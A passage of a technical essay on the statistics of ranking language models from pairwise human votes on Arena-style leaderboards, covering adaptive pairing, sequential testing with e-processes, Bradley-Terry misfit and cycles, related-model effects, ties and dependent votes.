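| A and B | 100 | 5.000 | 4.975 | 0.025 |
| C and D | 400 | 2.500 | 2.497 | 0.003 |

The reduction is eight times as large for A and B as for C and D, so the lottery picks A and B eight times as often. The win rate matters less than the number of votes. If C and D had also met 100 times but C had won 90 of the votes, the lottery would pick A and B only five times for every three times it picked C and D.

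The platform draws pairs by lottery because the confidence intervals are valid only if every pair keeps some chance of appearing and these chances settle down over time. Inverse weighting divides by each pair's probability of appearing, which would be zero for all other pairs if the platform always showed the most useful one.

To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and simulated new votes from those scores. Random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates to a precision of 0.2, which was 54% more than the 4,400 adaptive pairing needed. To estimate the scores to a precision of 0.3 in log-odds, random pairing needed 17,200 votes, only 5% more than the 16,400 adaptive pairing needed.

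The gains differ because a win rate uses only the votes on its own pair, while a score uses all of a model's votes. The platform had about 50 models at the time, which form 1,225 pairs. If the simulation included them all, 6,800 random votes gave each pair five or six on average, but left about 30 pairs with one vote or none. Adaptive pairing gives such pairs more votes. With 17,200 random votes, each model gets about 690, and chance rarely moves that number by more than 8%, so there is little imbalance to correct. The rule is also designed to improve win rates, so any benefit to the scores is a by-product.

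Arena ranks models by their scores, so the relevant saving is 5%. In mid-November, reliably comparing the top two models would have taken almost six times as many votes as they had, and a 5% saving would barely reduce that shortage. Arena may also have stopped using the adaptive rule, since it now samples public models mostly uniformly.

### Which battles are worth a vote

A vote gives the most information about a model's score when the two models are equally likely to win, because the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model wins. The table shows how many votes against a weaker or stronger opponent give as much information as 100 votes against an equal one.

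| Difference in Arena points | p(1 − p) | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 100 |
| 70 | 0.240 | 104 |
| 200 | 0.183 | 137 |
| 400 | 0.083 | 303 |
| 800 | 0.010 | 2,550 |

Avoiding very uneven matches saves votes, but there were none at the top of the leaderboard in mid-November, when the best 49 models were within 70 points of one another. Matching those models more closely would save at most 4% of votes.

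The platform can gain much more by choosing which models get votes. Head-to-head votes between two models are four times as efficient for comparing them as votes against other opponents. If only first place mattered, the platform could therefore send most of its votes to pairs of leading models, though this would make the other models' scores less precise.

If 100 models of similar strength share 100,000 decisive votes equally, each appears in 2,000 votes and has an interval of ±15 points. If half of all the places in battles instead go to ten new or leading models, those ten appear in 10,000 votes each and have intervals of ±7, while the other 90 appear in about 1,100 each and have intervals of ±20. The margin on the gap between two of the ten favored models falls from ±22 to ±10, and the margin between two of the other 90 rises to ±29. The margin between a favored model and one of the other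 90 stays at ±22, because the extra votes involving one only offset the missing votes involving the other.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tried to improve on Arena's rule for choosing pairs. They estimated how much each possible battle would narrow a chosen model's confidence interval, added the most useful one, and repeated this 12 times. On average across seven datasets, including basketball and tennis results, their method narrowed the interval more than an imitation of Arena's rule or random pairing did. In one dataset, their method narrowed it by 0.33%, the imitation of Arena's rule by 0.29%, and random pairing by 0.01%. In another, the imitation of Arena's rule narrowed it the most, by 0.39% against 0.28%.

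Most of the advantage over random pairing comes from simply including the chosen model. With 64 models, a random pair includes a given model once in 32 times, so 12 random battles usually miss it. The Arena-style rule is a fairer comparison, and the differences from it are small. The researchers also assigned the winner of each added battle from the current ranking instead of collecting votes.

In a second experiment, they chose battles to reduce the uncertainty of the whole leaderboard. Adding 25 battles to a dataset of 57,477 votes, an increase of only 0.04%, cut the summed variance of the scores by about 1%. The effect was this large because models with few votes dominate the sum. A model with 100 votes contributes as much as 20 models with 2,000 votes each. No pairing rule is therefore best for both reducing total uncertainty and determining which model is first. Total uncertainty falls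 most when the added battles involve models with few votes, but battles involving the leaders are the best way to determine first place.

### Lee's theorem about prompts

A researcher comparing two models might also try to save votes by collecting them mainly on certain types of prompt. Lee proves that this doesn't help much in the worst case. No allocation is more than a constant factor better than giving each type of prompt votes in proportion to how often it occurs.

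Suppose half of all prompts are about coding and half about writing, so a proportional split of 1,000 votes gives 500 to each. Moving to 800 coding votes and 200 writing votes helps if the models differ mainly in coding. But if they differ only in writing, the study collects two-fifths of the information it would have collected with the proportional split. When it isn't known where the models differ, only the proportional split rules out this kind of loss.

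Lee proves, however, that a study can gain from voting in two stages when a few types of prompt account for most of the difference. The first stage collects a small, equal number of votes on every type, and the second spends the rest of the budget on the 10 to 30% of types that show the largest differences. With m types, the first stage should have at least 10 × ln m votes per type, which for ten types is about 23 each, or 230 in all. Lee finds that differences in both Arena and MT-Bench are mostly spread evenly across types, so the second stage would seldom help.

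The theorem's constant is unspecified, so it doesn't rule out, say, halving the number of votes. The theorem also covers only how votes for one pair of models are divided among prompts, so it doesn't rule out savings from how votes are divided among pairs.

### Ranking models with 7 to 22% of the votes

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, choose both the pairs and the prompts. They choose pairs with a sorting algorithm. Once it has placed A above B and B above C, it can place A above C without any votes on that pair. Merge sort, one such algorithm, makes at most 213 comparisons to rank 46 models, which form 1,035 pairs.

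Within each comparison, a language model reads the available prompts and ten earlier results, then picks ten prompts that seem likely to separate the two models. The program collects votes, mostly on such prompts, until the evidence for one model is strong enough. Because this changes the mix of prompts, each vote is weighted to restore the original mix. Suppose two prompts are equally common and model A wins 90% of votes on the first and 60% on the second, so its overall win rate is 75%. If 80% of the votes fall on the first prompt, the raw win rate is 84%. Multiplying votes on the first prompt by 0.625 and votes on the second by 2.5 brings the win rate back to 75%.

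The researchers replayed stored votes from three datasets: 140,000 votes from LMArena, 16,000 from a second Arena collection called PPE, and 63,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. In each dataset, they ranked a large group of models in which every pair had been compared. They measured success by agreement, the average share of votes that go to the higher-ranked model of a pair. A random ranking has an agreement of 50%.

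| Dataset | Models | Votes used | Agreement | Bradley-Terry with all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The smallest figure comes from UltraFeedback, which Chiang and colleagues describe as a synthetic approximation of human preferences. On the human votes from LMArena, the method lost about an eighth of the full ranking's advantage over a random order.

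The alternatives needed more votes. Active Ranking, an older method that keeps comparing models until their win rates clearly differ, used 52 to 73% of the data and had the lowest agreement on every dataset. Active Testing, which selects the prompts with the most uncertain outcomes, used 17 to 31% when combined with sorting.

Choosing prompts contributed little to the savings. In a separate test on single pairs, the language model's choices needed fewer votes than random prompts in 57 to 59% of trials. On the LMArena data, this figure had a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the advantage there could easily be luck. The paper's formula for the ideal case shows why the gain is limited. If model A wins 80% of votes on half the prompts and 30% on the other half, knowing these rates exactly would save about 20% of the votes. For two models close in strength, such knowledge can never save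 much more than half. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, likewise found that random questions sometimes beat adaptively chosen ones when testing a single model.

Choosing questions adaptively has worked better on benchmarks that software can score. With 2% of the full budget, the method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) produced a ranking that had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.73 with the full ranking, 0.12 higher than with random questions. This means about 87% of model pairs were in the same order as in the full ranking, compared with 81% for random questions. Arena has less room to do this because its visitors write their own prompts. At most, it could choose which models to compare after reading each prompt.

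Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues got much of the remaining saving by tolerating errors. With the same 5% error limit for every pair, quicksort, another sorting method, used 12 to 30% of the votes. The researchers then used 20 pilot votes per pair to estimate its difficulty, and set looser limits for pairs that were close or likely to need many votes. This cut votes by another 27 to 41%. They allowed limits as high as 99%, at which almost any evidence ends the comparison.

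That is a sensible way to get a good overall order with few votes, and it doesn't contradict Lee. Lee calculates how many votes it takes to detect a small difference reliably, and the sorting method saves votes by not requiring that reliability. Ranking two close models in the wrong order barely changes the average agreement. Among 46 models, swapping two that are 10 points apart lowers it by about 0.003 percentage points. The method could therefore put the top models in the wrong order and still show nearly perfect agreement.

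### The cost of repeated looks

Adaptive methods check the results while votes are still coming in, and each check is another chance to be wrong. A test's 5% false positive rate holds only if the analyst runs the test once, at a time fixed in advance. Suppose two models are equally good, and an analyst repeats the test after every batch of votes and stops at the first significant result. With batches of equal size, the chance of a false positive grows as follows.

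| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

With unlimited looks, the analyst will eventually find a significant difference between any two equal models.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) found the same problem in rankings. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 exam questions and computed rank intervals 200 times along the way. Standard intervals at the 5% level produced at least one false claim in 30 to 51% of runs, depending on the test, compared with 3 to 4% with a single planned look. The cause is the same, although their simulation used right and wrong answers to shared questions instead of votes.

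Arena's published intervals are open to the same misuse. They work for a reader who decides in advance to check the leaderboard on 1 December. A reader who refreshes the page every day and announces a winner as soon as two intervals separate will be wrong more often than the stated confidence level implies. The gap on that day will also tend to be larger than the true gap.

One remedy is to schedule a few looks at the data and make each test stricter. With five equally spaced looks, requiring a gap of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 at each look keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. This works only if the analyst keeps to the schedule, which is hard on a public leaderboard.

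### Testing by betting

A more flexible remedy treats the test as a series of bets. For example, a gambler might start with $1 and stake 20% of their money on model A before every vote. A win for A multiplies their money by 1.2, and a win for B multiplies it by 0.8. If the models are equal, both outcomes are equally likely and the multipliers average to 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If A is better, a suitable stake makes the money grow.

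Suppose the first eight votes go A, A, B, A, A, A, B, A. The gambler's wealth is then

1.20, 1.44, 1.15, 1.38, 1.66, 1.99, 1.59, 1.91.

The threshold for declaring A better is 20 dollars. The gambler would have 7.5 dollars after 100 votes split 60 to 40, and about 20.5 dollars after 150 votes split 90 to 60.

The threshold of 20 corresponds to an error rate of 5%. If 1,000 such gamblers bet on equal models and each stops on reaching 20 dollars, their expected average wealth can't exceed the 1 dollar each started with, so on average no more than 50 of them reach 20 dollars. This holds however long they play and however often they check. Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process and the resulting test anytime-valid. To test both directions, a second gambler bets on B. Raising both thresholds to 40 keeps the total error rate at 5% for equal models.

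Being able to check the results at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. With an ordinary test, the 60 to 40 split would already be significant, or nearly so. Power also depends on the size of the stake. If A's true chance of winning is only 52%, a gambler who stakes 20% each time will lose money in the long run and never detect the difference. Khosravi and Huo therefore average over several gamblers with different stakes.

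Betting doesn't remove the shortage of votes either. For a 10-point gap, a gambler who knew the best stake would reach 40 dollars after about 8,900 decisive votes on average, compared with 12,700 for the fixed test with 90% power. But about one run in five would need more than 12,700. Nobody knows the gap beforehand, so finding a good stake also uses up votes.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to human votes as they arrive. Its method, SERPANT, keeps an e-process for each direction of each pair and chooses further battles as in a tournament, concentrating on the models that are hardest and most important to tell apart. It can stop early, or look only for the best few models. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT divides the allowed error equally among all these tests. With 20 models, each gambler must then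 reach 7,600 dollars instead of 40. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes only about 2.4 times as many votes, or about 4.1 times as many with 427 models.

Khosravi and Huo also found that it helps to stop testing each model as soon as its own status is clear. In simulations with 20 models, identifying the top three this way took 22% of a full evaluation, compared with 84% when testing continued on every model until the last one's status was clear. A leaderboard could similarly stop collecting votes on models that clearly can't reach the top, though their confidence intervals would be wider.

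SERPANT's guarantee assumes independent votes on prompts from an unchanging mix. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. Its error rate stayed within the set limit when questions were independent and similar, but exceeded it when answers within a dialogue depended on one another. The method also failed when each model was better on some questions and worse on others. These results show that a test that allows stopping at any time can still fail when its other assumptions don't hold. They aren't evidence that SERPANT fails on Arena, because Gu and colleagues didn't design it for repeated runs of a fixed benchmark.

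### What a live trial could show

The evidence for savings comes mostly from votes that researchers simulated, replayed or assigned, and real voters could change the result. Lee found that ties are more common between close models, but Tang and colleagues did not. If Lee is right, adaptive pairing will produce more ties. Visitors might also leave sooner if they keep seeing two answers they can hardly tell apart.

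A randomized trial on the live site would show whether adaptive pairing saves votes. Arena could assign each visitor at random to one of three pairing rules: uniform pairing, the 2024 rule, or a rule that concentrates on pairs of top models whose order is still uncertain. It would then fit scores to each group's votes on their own and compare how many votes each rule needed to reach the same interval width and how many of the ten leading models each rule could separate. To check whether narrower intervals were also accurate, Arena would need to compare them with results from another large set of uniformly paired votes. It could also enter a few models twice under different names and count how often each rule wrongly separated the copies.

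Such a trial could detect large savings in votes but not small ones. Even with a perfect reference for measuring error and 427 models on the leaderboard, the ratio of two rules' squared errors would have a standard error of about 10%. That is precise enough to confirm that a rule saves a third of the votes. To confirm a saving of 5%, Arena would have to repeat the trial many times or rely on the calculated interval widths.

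## Whether win rates fit a single scale

Better pairing and more votes reduce the random error in a model's score, but they help only if one score per model can describe how people vote. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that if A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A beats C with odds of 4 to 1. Voters may not behave this way, and the software will produce scores either way.

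### A cycle of three models

Suppose A beats B in 60% of decisive votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. No ranking fits these results, because whichever model is ranked first loses to one of the others in 60% of their decisive votes. If the platform shows the three pairs equally often, each model wins half its votes and all three get the same score. Showing one pair more often than the other two makes the scores differ and produces a ranking, even though the win rates within each pair are unchanged.

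| Share of votes on A–B, B–C and C–A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | +14 | −14 | 0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | +29 | −29 | 0 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | +29 | −29 |

When 80% of the votes compare A with B, A leads C by 29 points even though C beats A 60% of the time. The margin of error on that lead is ±16 points after 10,000 votes and ±5 after 100,000. The platform could rank any of the three models first, with narrow intervals, by changing only how often each pair is compared.

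Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no scores fit exactly, the Bradley-Terry fit picks the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often people compare it.

With the inverse weighting of Chiang and colleagues, the three models tie in every row of the table. But the scores still depend on which models are on the leaderboard. Suppose a developer adds a second model that performs exactly like C. A still wins 60% of its votes against B but wins 40% against each of the two Cs, or 46.7% overall, while B wins 53.3% overall. This puts B 35 points ahead of A.

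The sandwich estimate measures random error in the best-fitting scores for one mix of pairs and one list of models, and it does so correctly in these examples. It doesn't account for changes in the mix or the list, and a higher-ranked model could still lose a direct comparison with a lower-ranked one.

### Apparent cycles and odds that don't add up

Chance alone produces many apparent cycles. If three models are equally good, the majority in each pair is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so about a quarter of such triples will look cyclic. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in an early Arena dataset, but that the win rates as a whole did not form a consistent order. These are raw win rates, so chance would produce some inconsistencies among close models even if a single scale were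 exactly right.

Preferences can also fail to fit a single scale even when they contain no cycles. In an example adapted from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majorities rank them A, B, C. But when each pair is compared equally often, A wins 60% of its votes and B wins 64%, so the fit puts B about 20 points ahead of A.

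These preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the majority preferences form a consistent order. They violate strong stochastic transitivity, under which A would have to beat C at least as often as B does, which is 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still and requires A to beat C 92% of the time. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives other examples of transitive preferences that Bradley-Terry fits poorly.

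According to Xing, one set of scores reproduces all the win rates if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of models. In the example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 0.41 + 1.99 − 0.41 = 1.99. For the 60% cycle, the sum is three times the log-odds of 60%, or 1.22.

### How many votes a test needs

The loop sum gives a simple test of whether a single scale fits three models. With n decisive votes on each pair and win rates near 50%, the sum has a standard error of about √(12/n). Showing that the models form a cycle is harder, because each of the three majorities must be statistically significant on its own.

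To show that preferences are transitive, a researcher has to reverse the usual test, as an equivalence test does for two models. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, starts by assuming that transitivity fails and looks for evidence against that assumption. A cycle among three models could run in either of two directions. For each direction, Toyoda adds up the evidence from pairs whose majority runs the other way, then keeps the smaller of the two totals. The test affirms transitivity at the 5% level if the smallest total across all triples exceeds 4.23.

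The table gives the number of decisive votes needed on each pair for 90% power with three models chosen in advance. The first two results columns are for a real cycle, and the last is for a real order.

| Win rate in each pair | To show that no scale fits | To show the cycle | To show that an order is transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 360 | 280 |
| 55% | 350 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| 52% | 2,200 | 8,900 | 7,000 |

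Researchers can therefore reject a single scale with a quarter of the votes needed to establish a cycle. They need many more votes if they search for cycles instead of naming three models beforehand. Sixty-four models form 41,664 triples, and with a Bonferroni correction for all of them, establishing a cycle in which each model beats the next 60% of the time takes about 1,100 votes per pair.

Toyoda simulated the same 60% cycle, alone and with up to 12 other models, using 100 to 900 votes per pair. The test never wrongly affirmed transitivity in 2,000 runs of each setting. But it requires an equal number of votes on every pair, which Arena doesn't have. It would also work less well at the top of the leaderboard, where many pairs are close to even.

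### Testing for misfit in Arena votes

Xing combined the evidence from many loops in the public dataset of 57,477 votes and 64 models. Without ties, the dataset averages only about 20 votes per pair, so Xing kept the pairs with at least 100. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder.

The remainder made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from a single scale. Only 0.8% of the simulations produced a remainder as large as the real one, so the formula is probably wrong, but not by much. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that the scores lose 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the 1 bit that an even vote carries.

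The name "cyclic remainder" is misleading, because transitive preferences like those in the 60% and 88% example also leave one. So the result doesn't show that any three Arena models form a cycle. Xing notes that mixing votes from different people and prompts can create such a pattern. The groups of voters who disagree could also create it.

A test of whether win rates fit a single scale works only if the compared pairs form loops. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests can't detect any misfit when the pairs form a tree, meaning a network without loops. If models A and C are each compared only with B, then whatever the results, some set of scores will reproduce them. Adding direct votes between A and C creates a loop, which makes it possible to detect a misfit.

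### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a more specific departure. They studied 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs by relationship. Some were dated versions of one model, some were different sizes from one generation, and some came from the same lab but different generations. The rest were unrelated. They then added a multiplier k to the formula:

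log-odds that A wins = k × (a − b).

For unrelated pairs, k is fixed at 1. A value above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

| Relationship | Pairs | Multiplier (95% interval) | Slope of direct on indirect results | Multiplier in newer votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.28 | 1.24 |
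| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (fixed) | 0.99 | 1 (fixed) |

Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, which corresponds to a lead of 105 Arena points. Their results against the same other models implied a win rate of 60.3%, or a lead of 73 points.

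The slopes in the table come from a check that doesn't depend on the fitted scores. For each pair with at least three shared opponents, Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct log-odds with those implied by the shared opponents. For example, if A's log-odds against C are 0.5 and B's are 0.2, A's log-odds against B should be 0.3. The direct and implied log-odds use separate votes, and under Bradley-Terry they should match on average, giving a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs and clearly higher for related pairs. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the result for unrelated pairs shows that the method itself doesn't exaggerate direct results.

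The timing of the votes doesn't seem to explain the effect either. Arena often tests a new model heavily in its first weeks, but giving every model a separate score for each week left the version multiplier at 1.36. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

The replication, which covers 135,634 votes on 53 newer models from April to July 2025, is weaker. All three multipliers were above 1, and together they differed significantly from 1 (p = 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for overdispersion). But versions no longer differed clearly from models that merely shared a lab. When Bakshi and colleagues required 50 decisive votes per pair instead of 30, the interval for each multiplier reached 1 or nearly did. The evidence supports the direction of the effect well but gives only weak support for its size.

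A multiplier changes the size of a lead but never its direction, so the effect produces no cycles and hardly changes the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores, models moved by an average of 2.2 points and at most 8, though 8 points is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026. No two related models of this kind swapped places, and no model moved more than three ranks. The correction does not affect votes between unrelated models, which made up about 89% of the total.

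### Ties between similar models

Related models also tie more often, in 44% of battles between versions of a model and 43% of those between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Counting ties as half wins, as Arena's default board does, therefore offsets part of the extra decisiveness and lowers the multipliers to 1.19 for versions, 1.10 for sizes and 1.06 for models from the same lab.

Two older models treat a tie as a separate outcome. In the Rao-Kupper model, voters call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. In Davidson's model, the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the ratio

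e^a : e^b : ν × e^((a + b)/2),

where ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 1, two equal models tie a third of the time. At a gap of 100 points they tie 32% of the time, and at 400 points 22%. Ties should therefore depend little on the gap among leading models, which may help explain why Tang and colleagues found almost no such pattern. The ratio of A's wins to B's is the same as in Bradley-Terry, so if Davidson's model is right, dropping ties doesn't distort the scores. With this model and all ties included, Bakshi and colleagues estimated multipliers of 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13.

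A single value of ν, or a single threshold, is too simple to describe ties on Arena. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, fitted both kinds of tie model to 1.37 million comparisons and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. The researchers then let the threshold vary by pair, building it from a set of numbers for each model, and cut the error by a factor of about 100. But the version they feature uses 20 numbers per model, or 2,580 in all, to describe ties in 3,455 pairs, so a close fit to the same votes is unsurprising.

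### Why similar models are easier to tell apart

Correlated errors are a plausible cause. Suppose an answer's appeal is the model's score plus a random error, because any model does better on some prompts than on others. Two versions that share training data will often answer the same question wrongly or get the same obscure fact right. These shared errors cancel when a voter compares the two answers, which makes the remaining difference in quality easier to see.

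If the errors of two related models have a correlation ρ and those of unrelated models have a correlation ρ₀, then

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

If unrelated models have uncorrelated errors, the multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.47 between versions. Bakshi and colleagues call this a lower limit because unrelated models probably share some errors too.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic example in which half of all travelers prefer red buses to blue ones, and two equally popular red buses compete with one blue bus. A model with one score per option gives all three buses the same score and predicts that two thirds of travelers will choose a red one. Only half will, because the second red bus takes its passengers mostly from the first. Similarity also affects choices between two options. If one red bus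 is slightly cheaper, almost everyone choosing between the red buses will take it, but few people who prefer blue will switch to it for the small saving.

Arena never shows three answers at once, so Bakshi and colleagues used four language models as judges to test the bus prediction. As predicted, adding a near-copy of a model to the choice took votes mostly from that model, shifting the log-odds by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16). When they compared choices within the same prompt, the shift fell to 0.03, with an interval that included zero. Part of the effect may therefore come from related models doing well and badly on the same prompts.

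### What votes on pairs can't reveal

Pairwise votes can't reveal the full pattern of correlations between errors, however many people vote. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove this for three or more options with normally distributed errors. In the simplest case, all the models are equally good, and every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that votes for the best of three answers are enough to recover the correlations.

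Ameli and colleagues ran into the same limit when they added correlations to their statistical model of Arena votes. They divided each score gap by a measure of that pair's variability, which they calculated from a few numbers for each AI model. Many different sets of correlations gave the same predictions, so they interpreted only the variability of each pair, which the votes can determine.

Xing describes another ambiguity, which arises when voters overlook a difference that matters, such as a subtle factual error. In Xing's model, the log-odds are the real difference in quality multiplied by the attention voters give it, plus any default preference for one of the answers. Votes alone can't distinguish a difference of 0.1 that everyone notices from a difference of 1 that voters mostly miss, because both can produce log-odds of 0.1. But limited attention should make models that are hard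 to tell apart look closer than they are, and Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite for near-copies.

Bakshi and colleagues avoided these limits by estimating only three multipliers, for relationships they had defined in advance, with unrelated pairs as the reference. If every pair had its own multiplier, they could not have used the votes to separate the multipliers from the scores.

### Do models that allow cycles predict better?

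If real cycles were common, a method that could represent them should predict new votes better than Bradley-Terry. Bakshi and colleagues tested several alternatives, including one that can represent cycles using four extra numbers per AI model, and their own implementation of the correlation model by Ameli and colleagues. They measured log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a method gave to the actual result. Plain Bradley-Terry with ties scored about 1.05 per vote.

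The flexible models improved on this by at most 0.0002 and did worse on pairs absent from their training data. By comparison, a method that correctly predicted a cycle in which each model beats the next 60% of the time would gain 0.02 on each decisive vote over one that gave every pair even odds. Any cycles on Arena are therefore either much weaker than that, confined to a few models, or too hard to learn from the available votes. None of these would justify replacing the scores.

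Correcting for relationships between models helped slightly more, by about 0.001, but 95% of that gain came from predicting ties better. On decisive votes between related models, plain scores gave log-odds about 9% too close to even. Multipliers from the 2024 data overcorrected when applied unchanged to the 2025 models, and they did not measurably improve predictions of the winner. In those newer votes, the best multiplier on scores from unrelated opponents was only about 1.1.

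### Comparing a new version with the old one

A developer deciding whether to release a new version needs to know how often people prefer it to the current one. Estimates of this rate can be biased when they are based on scores from battles against other models. Bakshi and colleagues simulated 66 comparisons between versions or sizes, using their 2024 multipliers. The table shows the typical error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points.

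| Decisive votes | Against other models, plain scores | Against other models, corrected scores | Head to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

About 260 direct votes bring the typical error down to 3 points. Without a correction, votes against other models never bring it below about 2.5 points, because adding votes reduces the random error but not the bias. The corrected scores do better, but the simulation assumes the multiplier is known exactly, which it isn't. If the true multiplier is nearer 1.1, as the newer votes suggest, the bias is only about 1 point, though direct votes would still be more precise.

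Developers can avoid this bias by running the two versions against each other and counting the wins, which is also more efficient. With 1,000 decisive votes, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points, and the result doesn't depend on a score or a multiplier.

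## How dependent and careless votes widen the error

Even in a direct test between two versions of a model, the stated margin of error is correct only if the votes are independent. A thousand votes from a thousand people meet this condition, but if ten enthusiasts cast them all, they probably don't, because someone who likes a model's style will tend to vote for it again. Other votes may carry no information because the voter clicked without reading.

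### Several votes from one person

The design effect is the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of an estimate. If everyone casts m votes, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

The interval becomes wider by the square root of this factor, and n votes are worth only n divided by it.

By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. If the correlation ρ between votes by the same user were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.17, and the votes would be worth about 208,000 independent ones. Confidence intervals that treated every vote as independent would then be 8% too narrow, before counting other sources of error.

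Differences in taste can make ρ larger than that. In the earlier example of two groups, one picked model A 75% of the time and the other 25%, which makes ρ about 0.24. When 10,000 people voted once each, A's lead was 35 ± 7 points. If 1,000 people had voted ten times each, the margin would have been ±12 points.

The average of 2.7 votes also understates the problem, because a few people vote far more than the rest. When voters cast unequal numbers of votes, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared vote counts divided by the total number of votes, which gives heavy voters more weight. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 release of 33,000 votes from 13,000 internet addresses. Only 42 voters cast at least 50 votes each, but together they cast 4,321. This makes m at least 15, compared with a plain average of 2.5. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect would be at least 2.4, and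 intervals would have to be at least 56% wider.

That calculation applies if all the votes compare the same two models. On a leaderboard, each person's votes are spread over many models, and a model's score depends mainly on the votes that involve it. Liu and colleagues had 20 models. If 20 models are drawn equally often, each appears in a tenth of the battles. With the same 15 votes per person, a model's interval would then have to be only about 7% wider. The effect is larger for models that the platform shows often. For a model that appears in a third of all battles, the interval would have to be about 22% wider.

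### Resampling voters instead of votes

The ordinary bootstrap draws single votes at random. To allow for dependence, the software can draw voters instead and include every vote by each voter it draws. If people who vote often and have strong tastes influence the scores, the scores will vary more from one resample to the next.

The sandwich estimate has a similar version, which adds up each voter's misses before squaring them:

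variance of the score ≈ Σ(sum of one voter's misses)² / (Σp(1 − p))².

Suppose someone votes for A three times, each time with a miss of ½. Squaring each miss and then adding the squares contributes 0.75 to the numerator, while adding the misses before squaring contributes 1.5², or 2.25. If a voter's misses point in different directions, they partly cancel when added.

Both methods need many voters, however many votes each one casts. *WorldJen* (2026) ranks six video generators from 2,696 votes by seven people and computes its intervals by resampling votes. Each model has about 900 votes. If ρ were only 0.05 and all seven people had voted equally often, those 900 votes would be equivalent to about 120 independent votes, and the intervals would have to be 2.7 times as wide. More votes from the same people could never raise that equivalent number above 140. The published intervals show how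 much the scores might change if these seven people voted again, so they are a poor guide to how the scores would change with other viewers.

To account for dependent votes, *CoArena* (2026), a design for ranking AI agents that operate computers, groups votes by judge and requires a minimum number of judges. Its worked example has 211 votes from 211 judges. If three judges had cast all 211 votes, the method would not produce a confidence interval.

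LMArena's public example for its ranking software reads only the names of the two models and the winner of each battle. Because the data has no column identifying the voter, the calculation has to treat all votes as independent.

### Votes that influence later votes

Since May 2025, users have been able to continue a conversation after voting. The platform then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. If the vote was a tie, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side. LMArena (2025) reports that the longest conversation had 118 votes, but that about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation, which implies an average of 1.4 votes per conversation.

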